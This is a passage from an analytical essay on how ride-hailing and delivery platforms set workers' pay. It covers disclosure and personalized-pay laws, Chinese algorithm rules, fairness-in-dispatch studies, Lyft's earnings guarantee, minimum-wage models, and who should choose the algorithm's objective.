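American disclosure laws require companies to show drivers the figures for each trip, but not how the algorithm works. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-075, enacted in 2024, requires ride-hailing companies to tell drivers and riders how much the rider paid and how much the driver received. Union organizers told Calacci and colleagues that the FairFare data had helped them shape the bill and get it passed. Minnesota adopted a similar rule the same year. Companies there must show drivers the estimated time, distance and pay before they accept a trip, and must give them a receipt within 24 hours that includes the rider's fare.

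A receipt for each trip is more informative than the weekly average Uber shows drivers in London, which can hide a larger cut on expensive trips. A driver with receipts could notice this pattern and stop favoring trips just because they are expensive. But she sees the fare only after the trip, so she can't use it to decide whether to accept that trip.

It is also unclear whether disclosure would raise or lower pay. Drivers in the FairFare study thought the platform's share was much larger than it was. A driver who refuses trips because she believes Uber keeps more than half might accept more of them once she sees the receipts. In the $20 example, acceptance of the $10 offer would then rise above 60%, and the platform would have even less reason to offer $14. A driver who sees that Uber kept $25 of a $45 fare might instead accept fewer trips.

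No study seems to have measured how either law affected earnings. The FairFare data end in 2024, too early to test the effect of the Colorado law. Minnesota's law also introduced minimum rates per mile and minute, so simply comparing pay before and after it couldn't isolate the effect of the receipts. Colorado would be the better place to study that effect, because researchers could compare acceptance rates and pay there with those in a neighboring state before and after the receipts began.

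### Colorado's attempt to ban personalized pay

In 2026, Colorado's legislature passed *House Bill 26-1210*, which would have prohibited companies from using "surveillance data" to set "individualized" prices and wages. Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill on June 2, so it never took effect. Its text still matters because it is an unusually complete attempt to define personalized pay in law, and other states may copy parts of it.

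The bill defines surveillance data as data about a person's characteristics, online behavior or biometrics that a company obtains through observation, inference or surveillance. Online behavior includes habits, preferences and financial circumstances. A driver's acceptance history would clearly count, as would a guess that she has a car payment due on Friday. Data about a group she belongs to would also count, so a company couldn't avoid the ban by sorting drivers into groups, such as the 32 that DiDi created.

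The ban would apply to any software that analyzes such data and is a "substantial factor" in setting pay. The bill defines that term broadly, as anything "more than a de minimis or incidental factor". A platform that let acceptance history change its offers by 5% could hardly argue that this was incidental.

The bill's definition of a wage, the most important one for platforms, covers bonuses and other incentives, along with "task assignments that have a direct impact on earnings". The bill would therefore have applied to bonuses and dispatch, which Uber's denials about fares do not address. Sending each trip to the driver whose reservation wage matches its pay would have counted as setting individualized wages. The bill would also have protected independent contractors, but not government workers.

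A company could defend itself by proving that it based individualized wages only on data about the worker directly related to her seniority or tasks, including her performance and any new business she generated. It would also have to prove that it had told workers in plain language which data it used and how. The burden of proof would be on the company because it has access to the software and the driver doesn't.

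The word "performance" could have become a large loophole in the bill. DoorDash might argue that acceptance rates measure how reliably couriers perform, so it is allowed to give high-paying orders to those who rarely refuse. Couriers would reply that refusing a bad offer isn't poor performance, since contractors are free to choose their jobs. The bill didn't settle this, but it allowed the attorney general to write rules that could have.

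In other respects the bill may have been too broad. Its section on consumer prices permits differences based on distance, time, and supply and demand, but its section on wages has no such list. Ordinary dynamic pay would mostly be safe, because a higher rate at 5 p.m. needs no data about the driver. Dispatch is more doubtful, because a platform that sends a trip to the nearest driver uses her location, which is personal data, to assign a task that affects her earnings. The platform could argue that her distance from the passenger is directly related to the task, and a court would probably agree, but the platform would have to prove this if challenged. Copying the list into the section on wages would have removed most of the doubt.

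Companies that use such software would also have had to publish procedures for keeping the data accurate, telling workers how it affected particular wages, and letting them correct it. A violation would have been a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection law.

If the ban had taken effect, platforms could have kept the same objective but would have lost some of the information they use to pursue it. In the earlier example of three drivers with different reservation wages, a ban would return the platform to a single rate of $11. One driver would gain $3, but a trip worth $2 more than the third driver's reservation wage would no longer happen. If Uber is telling the truth that it doesn't personalize fares, a ban would mainly affect bonuses and dispatch, not fares.

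A Colorado bill with the same aim, House Bill 25-1264, died in 2025. That October, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 7, which focused more on human review than on data and would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

### A ban on all dynamic pay

In the UK, the Trades Union Congress wants to go further than Colorado. Partington (2026) reported in May that the TUC had called for a ban on "dynamic pricing" to protect workers from opaque, algorithmically set earnings. A ban this broad would apply even if every driver got the same offer for the same trip.

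The main advantage of a published rate is that drivers could check compliance themselves. If the rate is £1.20 a mile and 15p a minute, a driver who takes a 10-mile, 30-minute trip knows she should get £16.50. If she gets £15, her receipt is enough to prove the violation. By contrast, an inspector needs the software and somebody who can read it to find out whether a platform has used a driver's acceptance history.

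A single published rate doesn't pay drivers for the drive to the pickup, so more of them would refuse distant passengers. A law could reduce this problem by allowing published supplements, such as a payment for each minute of that drive or a fixed surcharge at busy hours. Without a pay floor, a platform could still comply by publishing a low rate, such as £0.90 a mile, which would make drivers' pay predictable but lower.

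### China's rules on how strict an algorithm may be

Chinese regulators have intervened more directly in what delivery and ride-hailing algorithms do. An article in the rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 requires platforms that organize work to protect workers' rights to pay and rest. They must also improve the algorithms that determine how orders are allocated, how pay is made up, working hours, and rewards and penalties. Platforms must therefore design these algorithms with workers' interests in mind, at least on paper. The article doesn't specify how much weight those interests should get against speed or profit, so a platform could claim to comply after almost any improvement.

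In 2021 and 2022, the transport ministry asked the main ride-hailing platforms to publish their pricing rules and a ceiling on their share of the fare, and to show drivers the platform's share of each order. The ceiling also ties drivers' pay to the fare again, so a platform can no longer raise the fare and keep the whole increase. But it can still cut a $20 fare to $12 to win customers from a rival, and with a 25% ceiling the driver may then get only $9 instead of $15.

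In July 2021, China's market regulator and six other bodies told food delivery platforms not to judge couriers by the "strictest algorithm". Platforms should instead "take the middle" when they set standards for the number of orders and for punctuality, and should relax delivery deadlines where appropriate. Suppose a platform predicts that a delivery will take 25 minutes if everything goes well, 32 minutes on a typical day, and 40 minutes in bad traffic. With a 25-minute deadline, most couriers will be late unless they speed or run red lights. A 32-minute deadline gives them enough time on a typical day, but customers wait longer.

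This constrains how the algorithm sets deadlines, which workers care about and a pay floor doesn't cover. But "the middle" depends on the data. If couriers already ride dangerously to meet tight deadlines, their past delivery times are too short, and an algorithm that takes the middle of those times will set another tight deadline. The platform would have to estimate how long the trip takes a courier who obeys traffic laws. Meituan's published results cover neither courier pay nor accidents, so we can't tell from them whether the guidance made couriers better off.

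## How worker welfare can be written into the algorithm

China's rules direct platforms to protect workers' pay and rest when they improve their algorithms, but software needs a formula to do this. Researchers have proposed several, which can lead to very different assignments of the same jobs. In the table, yᵢ is worker i's income after expenses over a period such as a week, and hᵢ is her logged-in time.

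| Approach | Formula | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | maximize (1 − λ) × profit + λ × Σ yᵢ | Workers' income counts alongside profit, with a weight λ between 0 and 1 |
| Profit with an earnings floor | maximize profit, subject to yᵢ ≥ M × hᵢ for every i | Everyone must make at least M per logged-in hour |
| Lowest income | maximize min yᵢ | The worst-paid worker comes first |
| Nash welfare | maximize y₁ × y₂ × … × yₙ | Doubling one worker's income makes up for halving another's |
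| Equal hourly income | minimize max(yᵢ/hᵢ) − min(yᵢ/hᵢ) | The gap between the best and worst hourly income should be small |

The last three formulas leave out profit, so a platform would have to combine them with a profit term or a limit on costs.

In a weighted sum, even a small weight on workers can change the result. In the earlier example of a $20 trip, offering $14 instead of $10 costs the platform 60 cents of profit on average and gives the driver $4.20 more. The algorithm therefore offers $14 if a dollar for the driver counts at least one-seventh as much as a dollar for the platform (λ ≥ 1/8).

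The weighted sum is less useful when the only question is how to split the money. *Sequential Offering in On-Demand Platforms* (2026) models a job that is worth v to the platform, pays w and costs the worker c. The platform gains v − w and the worker gains w − c, which add up to v − c, so pay cancels out. With equal weights, paying $14 to someone who would certainly accept $10 scores no higher than paying $10. If a worker's dollar counts for more than the platform's, every extra dollar of pay raises the score, so without a constraint the algorithm would give away the whole fare and more.

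### Two drivers and two rounds of jobs

A sum also does not reflect which workers get the money. Suppose two drivers share two identical rounds of work, and each round has one good job and one poor job. Driver A nets $18 on the good job and $7 on the poor one. Driver B, whose car burns more fuel, nets $15 and $6.

| Who gets the good jobs | A's income | B's income | Total | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
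| A both times | $36 | $12 | $48 | 432 |
| Each driver once | $25 | $21 | $46 | 525 |
| B both times | $14 | $30 | $44 | 420 |

Maximizing the total gives A both good jobs. Alternating the good jobs raises the lower income by 75%, from $12 to $21, and reduces the total by only 4%. Maximizing the lowest income, maximizing the product of the incomes, and setting a floor of $20 per driver all lead to alternating. No assignment meets a floor of $22, so the platform would have to add $1 to B's pay if it alternated, or $10 if it kept giving A the good jobs.

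A platform can't get the drivers to take turns just by giving B's income a higher fixed weight. A good job is worth $9 more to B than a poor one, and $11 more to A. If a dollar for B counts less than 11/9 as much as a dollar for A, A gets both good jobs, and if it counts more than that, B gets both. To alternate the good jobs between them, the software has to take into account what each driver has already earned.

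The result also depends on how long each worker is logged in. If A was logged in for three hours and B for one, giving A both good jobs would pay each of them $12 an hour. Alternating would pay A $8.33 an hour and B $21.

### Equal income in ride-hailing

Drivers who performed identically often earned vastly different incomes in the simulations in *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality* (2019).

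Sühr, Biega and colleagues (2019), in *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets*, tested whether dispatch could reduce such differences over time. They used a month of 2016 data from a taxi app in a large Asian city, with 1,462 drivers and 231,268 jobs. The app always sent the nearest free taxi, and the lower-earning half of the drivers got 28% of all income. The researchers replayed the jobs under other rules. Some simply served the driver with the lowest income first. Others minimized

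λ × inequality among drivers + (1 − λ) × inequality among customers.

They measured a driver's income as the length of her trips minus the distance she drove to reach the passengers. Because the data didn't identify customers, the formula's only goal for customers was to keep pickups short. The table compares five of the rules with sending the nearest taxi.

| Rule | Total driver income | Median driver income | Inequality of hourly income | Total pickup distance |
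| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest total income first | −41% | −38% | −21% | +190% |
| Lowest hourly income first | −42% | −38% | −97% | +194% |
| Equalize total income (λ = 1) | +0.3% | +4% | −7% | −1% |
| Equalize hourly income (λ = 1) | −3% | −30% | +444% | +13% |
| Equalize hourly income, but count customers equally (λ = 0.5) | +1% | +2% | −1% | −4% |

Matching the drivers with the lowest hourly income first made hourly incomes almost equal, but it cut the median driver's income by 38%. Drivers crossed the city to reach passengers and earned nothing for those miles. Matching the drivers with the lowest total income first had a further drawback, because drivers earned less per hour the longer they worked.

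The 444% increase came from a formula designed to equalize hourly income. The formula compared each driver with the highest hourly income any driver had reached so far. A driver who logged in briefly, got a good trip and left could set a target that full-time drivers could not reach. The gap was also easier to close for newcomers, because a $12 trip adds about $6 an hour to the average of a driver with two logged-in hours but only 12 cents to that of a driver with 100. The algorithm therefore kept giving trips to newcomers, and drivers with long hours earned almost nothing per hour. Sühr and colleagues suggest comparing drivers only with those who are currently free.

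The rules that worked better brought small gains. The researchers also attribute some of the shorter pickups to luck, because drivers in this dataset happened to end up closer to later customers. Equality couldn't fix the main problem: drivers were busy only about 20% of the time.

### When passengers reject some drivers

Xu and Xu (2020), in *Trading the System Efficiency for the Income Equality of Drivers in Rideshare*, study a different source of inequality. Passengers who see a driver's name and photo can cancel because of the driver's race or gender. A platform that wants few cancellations will then send passengers to the drivers they prefer, which leaves other drivers with less work.

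The paper measures fairness as the lowest match rate of any group of drivers, where the match rate is completed matches divided by the number of matches the group has room for. The algorithm first computes one plan that maximizes profit and another that maximizes fairness. When a request comes in, it follows the profit plan with probability α and the fairness plan with probability β. A refined version guarantees at least 0.46α of the best possible profit and 0.46β of the best possible fairness, or 23% of each when α and β are both one half. These are worst-case guarantees, and in the paper's experiments a simpler version always stayed above its own guarantee.

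Maximizing the lowest match rate can greatly reduce the total number of trips, as an example adapted from the paper shows. Suppose passengers always accept driver A but accept driver B only one time in ten, and a passenger who rejects a driver leaves. If the platform sends 110 requests to A, all 110 become trips. To give both drivers the same number of trips, it must send 10 requests to A and 100 to B. Each driver then completes 10 trips, and 90 passengers go without a ride. A platform could instead try to reduce the discrimination, for example by charging passengers who repeatedly cancel on certain groups of drivers.

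The experiments used New York taxi trips from 2013, but the researchers had to invent the race of each driver and passenger and the acceptance rates. Their measure also counts matches rather than earnings, so three $6 trips score the same as three $40 trips.

### Equal income in food delivery

Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2022), in *FairFoody*, replayed six days of orders from a large delivery platform in three Indian cities. A system that minimized delivery time left couriers with very unequal hourly incomes, mainly because of where they worked rather than how long or at what time of day. The researchers prefer equalizing hourly income to equalizing total income because equal hourly pay removes differences due to luck but still rewards couriers who choose to work more.

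Their algorithm minimizes the gap between the highest and lowest hourly income among couriers, but it cannot assign an order to a courier who is more than a set multiple of the nearest courier's distance away. Food delivery suits this approach because the food takes eight to ten minutes to prepare, so a courier from farther away can often arrive before it is ready.

The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same hourly income and close to 1 when one person gets everything. In the simulation, it fell from between 0.51 and 0.56 to less than 0.05, while the average delivery took only 6 to 12 seconds longer.

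However, the study counts income by the minute, including the drive to the restaurant, so a courier who comes from across town seems to earn more than one who was around the corner. But according to the paper itself, couriers typically get a small fixed fee per order. Under such a fee, the longer drive would raise their fuel costs but not their pay.

In a second paper, *Gigs with Guarantees*, the same six researchers (Nair, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) found that the earlier algorithm made couriers work 30–40% more to deliver the same orders. In the city with the most orders, average work per courier rose from 2.31 to 3.26 hours, and emissions rose by almost half.

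### An earnings floor that directs work to idle couriers

Nair and colleagues replaced equal income with a guarantee. The platform promises each courier a certain amount of paid work for her logged-in time and pays for any shortfall. If p is the pay per hour of work, W a courier's working hours and G her guaranteed hours, the platform minimizes

Σ pW + Σ p × max(0, G − W),

while also trying to keep deliveries fast. Suppose pay is $40 per hour of work, and a courier who is logged in for eight hours is guaranteed two hours of work. If she has worked an hour and a half so far, the platform already owes her another $20. Giving her a half-hour order costs nothing extra, while giving it to someone who has already met her guarantee costs $20. A platform that only wants to save money therefore sends the order to the courier who needs it.

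In simulations, this cost up to 25% less than adding the same guarantee to either of the two older systems. But in the city with the most orders, the platform paid couriers about 6% more than under the fastest-delivery system with no guarantee. The Gini coefficient there fell from 0.63 to 0.11, and deliveries took about 46 seconds longer.

The paper also shows that the cheapest guarantee matches the share of time couriers are busy. If they are busy 25% of the time, the platform should guarantee 15 minutes of work per logged-in hour. To meet a minimum wage of $10 an hour, it must then pay $40 per hour of work. In the ideal case, the total bill equals the minimum wage times all couriers' logged-in hours, so the platform can reduce it further only by letting fewer people log in. One version of the system predicts how much work each new courier will get and turns away those who would get too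 little, which reduced the payments for shortfalls by up to 70%.

Another version bases each courier's guarantee on how much work she is likely to get, given when and where she logs in. This raised the Gini coefficient from 0.11 to 0.33, because couriers in quiet areas got smaller guarantees. A further test simulated a form of personalized pay by raising or lowering guarantees by up to 20% depending on the courier's rating. It used random ratings because the data had none.

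None of these systems finds the best assignment for a whole day. Gupta and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can even guarantee an income gap within a fixed factor of the smallest possible, unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. *Towards Fairness in Online Service with k Servers* (2023) finds that maximizing the lowest income in food delivery is also computationally hard. A platform therefore has to settle for a good assignment every few minutes.

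### What newer work adds

All four studies are simulations that replay or imitate past demand and mostly assume that workers accept what the software assigns. *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems* (2023) warns against applying its methods without enough testing to make sure they don't harm drivers' livelihoods.

Some newer designs cover more decisions or take more interests into account. *LLM-ODDR* (2025) uses a large language model both to dispatch orders and to decide where idle drivers should go, giving preference to drivers with lower past earnings. Moving idle drivers makes sense if location causes much of the inequality, as it did in the Indian data. But the system needs to divide past earnings by hours worked, or it will penalize people who work longer, as in the taxi simulation. *HCRide* (2025) considers drivers' preferences together with fairness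 to passengers. Preferences matter because two drivers with the same hourly income aren't equally well off if one keeps getting trips she dislikes.

*A Stochastic Growth Model for Online Platforms* (2026) drops the assumption that workers always stay and looks for the best way to pay them over time when they have other work available. In its solution, early workers accept few jobs or low pay because seniority will give them priority later. The paper also describes a 2024 proposal by Iyengar and Singal, under which each worker can always expect a minimum number of future jobs. Seniority gives workers a reason to stay, but it conflicts with equal hourly income because newcomers would wait longer for the same work.

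### Lyft's 70% guarantee

The best evidence from a live platform concerns a simpler constraint. In February 2024, Lyft began guaranteeing drivers in some large markets at least 70% of what their riders paid each week, after taxes and other external fees. If a driver's rides bring in $1,000 in a week after these deductions and she has received $660, Lyft pays her another $40. Lyft also started showing drivers how it split the payment for each ride.

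*Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) uses data on about 47 million rides to compare drivers in the Los Angeles market with drivers in two neighboring markets that got the policy three months later. Depending on the method, drivers who got the guarantee worked 9–33% more hours for Lyft, and their hourly earnings rose by 18–81%. Lyft's revenue per hour from these drivers also rose, by 11–63%. The researchers conclude that drivers, riders and the platform all benefited.

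These estimates are probably too high. Weeks in which a driver didn't drive seem to count as zero hourly earnings, so part of the rise could come from people driving in more weeks rather than earning more per hour. A driver in a neighboring market also got the guarantee by completing a trip in Los Angeles, so she must have driven that week, while some drivers in the comparison group may not have. Li and colleagues adjust for differences in past activity, but this doesn't fully correct the bias. The lowest estimates, which compare the same drivers with the year before, seem the most credible. The study also counts only engaged hours.

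The guarantee itself may not have been the main cause of the extra hours. Drivers who had received more than 70% in every earlier week worked 31% more hours, compared with 42% for the others. The first group gained little or no money from the guarantee, so they may have responded to the new information or to the reassurance. The share of drivers' trips from busy areas also rose by 17% and the share at peak hours by 7%, and drivers canceled slightly more often.

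Like China's ceiling on the platform's share, the guarantee doesn't protect drivers against low fares. It also doesn't compensate them for time spent waiting. If a driver's rides bring in $1,000, Lyft owes her $700 whether she was logged in for 25 hours or 50.

### How much a market can raise hourly earnings

When workers' earnings rise, more people want to work, an effect the fair-dispatch studies mostly leave out. In Seattle, longer waits and lower tips cancelled out the gain in pay per delivery. Asadpour, Lobel and van Ryzin (2023), in *Minimum Earnings Regulation and the Stability of Marketplaces*, calculate how far hourly earnings can rise if anyone may still log in at any time.

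One paper studies a rule like New York's original one for ride-hailing, which raised minimum pay per trip when utilization fell. The higher pay attracts drivers, and the higher fares needed to fund it drive away customers. Utilization then falls again, which raises the minimum further and attracts more drivers. New York no longer updates utilization automatically, so this spiral can't start there by itself. The paper calls a market stable if pay doesn't grow without limit and the platform loses money in at most a limited number of periods.

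Let w* be the wage at which the hours drivers offer match the hours customers want, and p* the price at which customers spend the most in total. If p* is no higher than w*, the market can't sustain any increase in hourly earnings, because raising the price would only reduce what customers spend. Otherwise, the highest sustainable level z* satisfies

z* × S(z*) = p* × D(p*),

where S(z*) is the number of hours people would work for z*, and D(p*) is the number of hours of rides customers would buy at p*. At that level, paying everyone who logs in takes all the money customers can be made to spend.

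For New York, the paper starts from hourly earnings of $22.79, or $14.25 after the cost of the car. Its central estimates are that a 1% higher price reduces demand by about 0.6%, and that 1% higher earnings increase drivers' hours by about 4.2%. Prices would have to rise by 64%, which would reduce rides by 32%, so customers would spend about 11% more in total. But drivers would work 9% more hours, leaving a raise of only about 2% per hour. After expenses, hourly earnings would increase by 3%, to $14.71. Other estimates give increases between zero and 17%, still less than the city's goal of 21%.

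The result depends on the simplifying assumption that all of the customer's money initially goes to drivers, which leaves the platform no margin to give up. In reality, part of a raise can come out of the platform's share, as it did for New York's couriers. The 3% is therefore an estimate of only the gain that customers could fund. But the demand estimate is for the short term, and customers usually react more strongly over time, which would make the possible gain smaller. Two of the paper's authors worked at Lyft when they wrote an earlier version, and the third advises the company, which could have affected the choice of assumptions but not the mathematics.

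In the model, a platform that is allowed to limit the number of drivers can sustain a much larger raise. With the same demand curve, raising earnings after expenses by $5, from $14.25 to $19.25, would require 22% higher prices and reduce driving hours by one-eighth. The remaining drivers would be busy the whole time, which is unrealistic, but the comparison shows how much of the money pays for waiting time when anyone can log in.

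*Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (2025) simulates two competing platforms and finds more favorable results for mild minimum wages. With a weak or moderate minimum wage, fares settled at €1.20 per kilometer instead of €1.40. Under the weak minimum of €9.60 an hour, the platforms hardly had to top up anyone's pay. Stricter minimums could raise fares and threaten the platforms' survival. When the platforms could lock drivers out, their profits improved and the remaining drivers earned even more, but many others lost their work and customers got worse service.

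Removing a worker can raise the score on a welfare formula that counts only the people on the app, because the formula leaves out the removed worker's loss. In the two-driver example, the best possible lowest income is $21. If the platform removes B, A takes both good jobs and the lowest income on the app rises to $36.

### Which measure of welfare to use

Net pay per logged-in hour is the obvious first choice for measuring worker welfare. *Labor Welfare in On-Demand Service Platforms* calls pay per logged-in hour the effective wage. But a platform that has to report this number can raise it by logging out idle drivers, as Uber and Lyft did in New York. Logged-in hours can also include time workers spend doing something else or working on another app. If the platform counts only the hours of workers who accept most offers, it pressures workers to take bad jobs.

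Expenses are another difficulty, because the platform knows how far a driver goes but not what her car costs to run, and drivers have a reason to exaggerate if asked. Suppose B claims that each job costs her $5 more than it really does, so she appears to net $10 on a good job and $1 on a poor one. Maximizing the lowest income now gives her both good jobs, since the reported incomes are then $14 for A and $20 for B. B's real income rises from $21 to $30, while A's falls from $25 to $14. Nash welfare leads to the same result. Maximizing the total doesn't, because the false claim lowers B's reported income equally on good and poor jobs. The formulas that help low earners therefore also reward drivers for understating their income. Using an average cost per mile, as New York does, would prevent this kind of lie but underpay drivers who rent their cars.

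Equalizing incomes also weakens drivers' incentive to work hard, since others share the gains. *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling* (2021) describes a way to redistribute income among drivers while keeping most of the link between the value of a driver's work and her income. In one simulated setting, a driver who doubled the value of her work got about 80% more income on average.

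Steady income matters too. *Earning sans learning* (Freund and Hssaine, 2021) models workers who know little about their expected earnings and whose decisions to work depend partly on how much their earnings vary. An algorithm could maximize average income minus a penalty for variance. With a large enough penalty, it would choose two weeks at $800 each over one at $400 and one at $1,300. But it might also cut the $1,300 week to $400, because two equal weeks have no variance. Penalizing only the weeks below a target, such as $700, would avoid this.

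Safety is hard to include directly because accidents are rare. If a courier is injured once in 10,000 deliveries and makes 100 a week, she has an accident about every two years, too rarely for software to learn from her record. A platform could instead limit causes of accidents, such as very long shifts or deadlines a courier can't meet at a legal speed. It shouldn't score itself only on reported accidents, because it could then improve its score by discouraging reports. A limit on hours is still incomplete, because a courier who reaches it on one app can keep working on another.

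Workers benefit from choosing their own hours, but that benefit doesn't appear on a pay statement. Asadpour and colleagues cite an estimate by Chen and colleagues that the freedom to choose any hour, day and week was worth about 40% of their pay to Uber drivers. For someone who makes $20 an hour, that is $8 an hour, so a raise to $23 wouldn't make up for losing all of that freedom. The raise might make up for losing some of it, especially for a full-time driver who would have worked those hours anyway.

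A platform could comply with a rule that workers may choose their hours by leaving the app open day and night while offering almost no jobs outside the shifts it prefers. Measuring how many of their requested hours workers get would be better, but it would give them a reason to request more than they want. A formula that combines pay with the freedom to choose hours also needs a monetary value for each hour of freedom lost. A student who can drive only between classes would set that value much higher than someone who drives from nine to five.

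## Who should choose the objective

Workers differ in how much they value pay and free choice of hours, so somebody has to decide how much each counts. At present the platform decides. The main alternatives are a regulator who adds up everyone's gains, a rule that puts workers first, and a joint decision by the people the software affects.

### Leaving the choice to the platform

A platform has the data, can test a change within days, and loses money if the change drives people away. In the earlier example of a $20 trip, the platform offers $10 because 60% of drivers accept. If a rival app regularly offers $13 for similar trips, acceptance might fall to 40%. The platform would expect to earn $4.00 by offering $10 and up to $5.40 by offering $14, so it might well pay more even though no regulator has seen its formula.

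Defenders of this arrangement can also point to its existing benefits for drivers and riders. Chen and colleagues estimate that drivers value choosing their own hours at about 40% of their pay. *Ride-hailing and urban transportation* cites an estimate that riders got $1.60 in surplus for every dollar they spent on UberX, or about $6.8 billion across the United States in 2015. But that surplus comes from having the service at all, and riders would keep most of it under a somewhat different objective.

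The main objection is that drivers' ability to switch apps puts pressure on platforms only over terms that drivers can compare. Drivers can compare two offers on their screens, but not the trips they never see or how refusing one offer affects later ones. Loyalty tiers also discourage drivers from dividing their time between apps. And competition for riders can push pay down, since a platform that pays drivers more and charges riders more may lose riders to one that does neither.

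A defender could reply that these are reasons to improve competition, for example by banning penalties for refusing offers or letting drivers take their ratings to another app. This would help drivers in cities with two busy apps but do little where one app has most of the riders.

### A regulator who maximizes total surplus

A regulator could instead choose the rule that produces the largest combined gain for riders, drivers and the platform. In the $20 example, that means offering $14. This approach takes account of riders, who have no say in drivers' pay, and could also account for congestion.

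Surge pricing shows what the regulator would have to weigh. *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) compares it with a uniform price whose overall level Uber still chooses. The model uses data from Houston in spring 2017, when Uber was the only ride-hailing platform there. In the model, for every $100 in fares, surge pricing made riders $3.57 better off, cost drivers 98 cents, and cost Uber 50 cents in current profits. The total gain was $2.15. Riders at all income levels benefited, while drivers who worked long hours lost the most, especially women.

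A regulator who maximizes total surplus would keep surge pricing, and one who cares only about drivers would abolish it. A regulator could also keep it and compensate drivers. If riders paid drivers an extra $1 per $100 in fares, and nobody changed their behavior, riders would still be $2.57 ahead and drivers as a group would gain 2 cents. But drivers who work long hours would probably still lose, because their losses are larger than average.

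Other research is more favorable to drivers, but it addresses different questions. Olin Business School's *Research finds Uber's surge pricing benefits customers and drivers* (2017) describes work showing that everyone can benefit, but drivers could still have lost in Houston. Uber's *Surge pricing moves Uber's driver-partners* used an outage of the map that shows drivers where prices are high, and found that seeing the map raised drivers' revenue on surged trips by up to 70%. Some of that gain may have come at the expense of drivers whose map was down, so it doesn't measure the effect of surge pricing on drivers as a whole. Castillo's data are from 2017, before Upfront Fares, under which a driver's pay no longer has to follow the rider's price.

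Total surplus ignores who gets the money. In the example of three drivers with different reservation wages, a single rate of $14 and pay fitted to each driver both produce a total surplus of $15, but drivers get $9 of it under the single rate and nothing under fitted pay. Economists often reply that the rules should make the total as large as possible and that taxes and benefits should then redistribute it. That leaves the regulator relying on somebody else to redistribute the money, and a city's taxi commission can't make a legislature do that.

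### Putting workers first

Shareholders usually control a company, and one common justification is that they bear the risk, since they get only what remains after everyone else is paid. Drivers bear a similar risk. They buy the car and the fuel, and go unpaid when nobody needs a ride. In *California rideshare drivers join counterparts in unionization push* (Buhl, 2026), Margarita Penalosa, a full-time driver in Los Angeles, says she used to make $30 an hour after expenses and now makes $6 to $10, driving most days and sometimes for 14 hours or more. Her account may not be typical, but it shows how much risk a driver can carry without seeing the formula that sets her pay. If bearing risk justifies control, drivers should have some control too.

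Investors might answer that drivers can leave at any time, whereas money spent on building a platform can't be recovered. A student with a paid-off car can leave at any time, but someone who took out a loan to drive can leave less easily.

A more serious objection is that other people can be badly off too, such as riders with low incomes and would-be drivers shut out by a cap on access. If workers had absolute priority, a gain of one cent for drivers would justify any loss to these people. A weight on workers' income or an earnings floor avoids this by giving workers limited priority, but someone has to choose the weight or the floor.

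### Deciding together

If no single party can be trusted to choose the objective, the people affected could choose it jointly. They know things the platform's data doesn't show, such as which pickups feel dangerous, and they may accept an unfavorable result more readily if they helped make the choice. They can't negotiate over every trip, but they could agree on a few constraints, such as a pay floor or a ban on using acceptance history, and let the platform optimize within them.

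Riders are harder to include in the decision than drivers. Drivers can organize because many of them depend on the work. Someone who takes two rides a month has little reason to attend a meeting about fares, so a joint decision by drivers and platforms could easily pass the cost on to riders.

### What drivers disagree about

Workers also disagree with each other. *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing* (Fong, 2026) extrapolates from a study of Uber drivers to estimate that about a fifth of US ride-hailing drivers work more than 35 hours a week. If that fifth averages 40 hours and everyone else averages 10, full-time drivers do half of the driving. They would have only 20% of the votes if each driver got one, but 50% if votes were proportional to hours.

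Full-time and occasional drivers can want opposite things. A full-time driver might welcome a cap on the number of drivers because she would wait less between trips, but an occasional driver might lose access to the platform. Newcomers and established drivers are similarly divided over seniority.

Suppose three equally large groups are choosing between three rules. The first lets anyone log in at any time. Under the other two, the platform caps access and assigns shifts either by seniority or by lottery.

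| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Established full-time drivers | Seniority | Open access | Lottery |
| Occasional drivers | Open access | Lottery | Seniority |
| Newcomers who want full-time work | Lottery | Seniority | Open access |

Seniority beats open access by two groups to one, open access beats the lottery, and the lottery beats seniority. Whichever rule is in place, a majority would prefer another. If drivers first vote between seniority and open access, and then between the winner and the lottery, the lottery wins. Starting with a different pair produces a different winner, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

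The problem extends beyond majority voting. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, a method of combining rankings must let one person's preferences decide the result if it always produces a consistent group ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two options only by how people rank those two. Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that AI developers face the same kind of problem when they train a model on the judgments of people who disagree. Developers have to decide whose judgments to collect and how to combine them, and a platform that surveyed its drivers would have to make the same choices.

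Drivers could make some progress by bargaining. If open access is worth only $5 a week to occasional drivers, and a cap is worth $40 a week to full-time drivers, the full-timers could give up part of their gain to compensate the others. But somebody would have to find out what each rule is worth to each driver, and drivers who expect compensation have a reason to exaggerate.

### Participatory design

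Researchers have tried involving the people affected by an algorithm in building it. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh nonprofit that sends donated food to organizations serving people in need. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations each helped build a model of their own priorities, for instance by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. For each donation, the models ranked the organizations and the software combined the rankings using the Borda count, which gives an organization more points the higher each model ranks it.

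The method always produces a score, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. With two points for a first choice and one for a second, all three rules in the drivers' example get three points. If the votes of established drivers counted 20% more, seniority would win with 3.4 points, against 3.2 for open access and 3 for the lottery. Because these weights can decide the result, it matters who sets them. In Pittsburgh the participants did, and they gave the largest weight to the nonprofit's staff.

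A nonprofit that asks for help is also an easy case, because none of its staff profit from paying anyone less. For *Algorithmic Management Reimagined for Workers and by Workers* (2022), Zhang and colleagues held design sessions where ride-hailing drivers could redesign the software around their own well-being, but no platform had promised to build what the drivers proposed.

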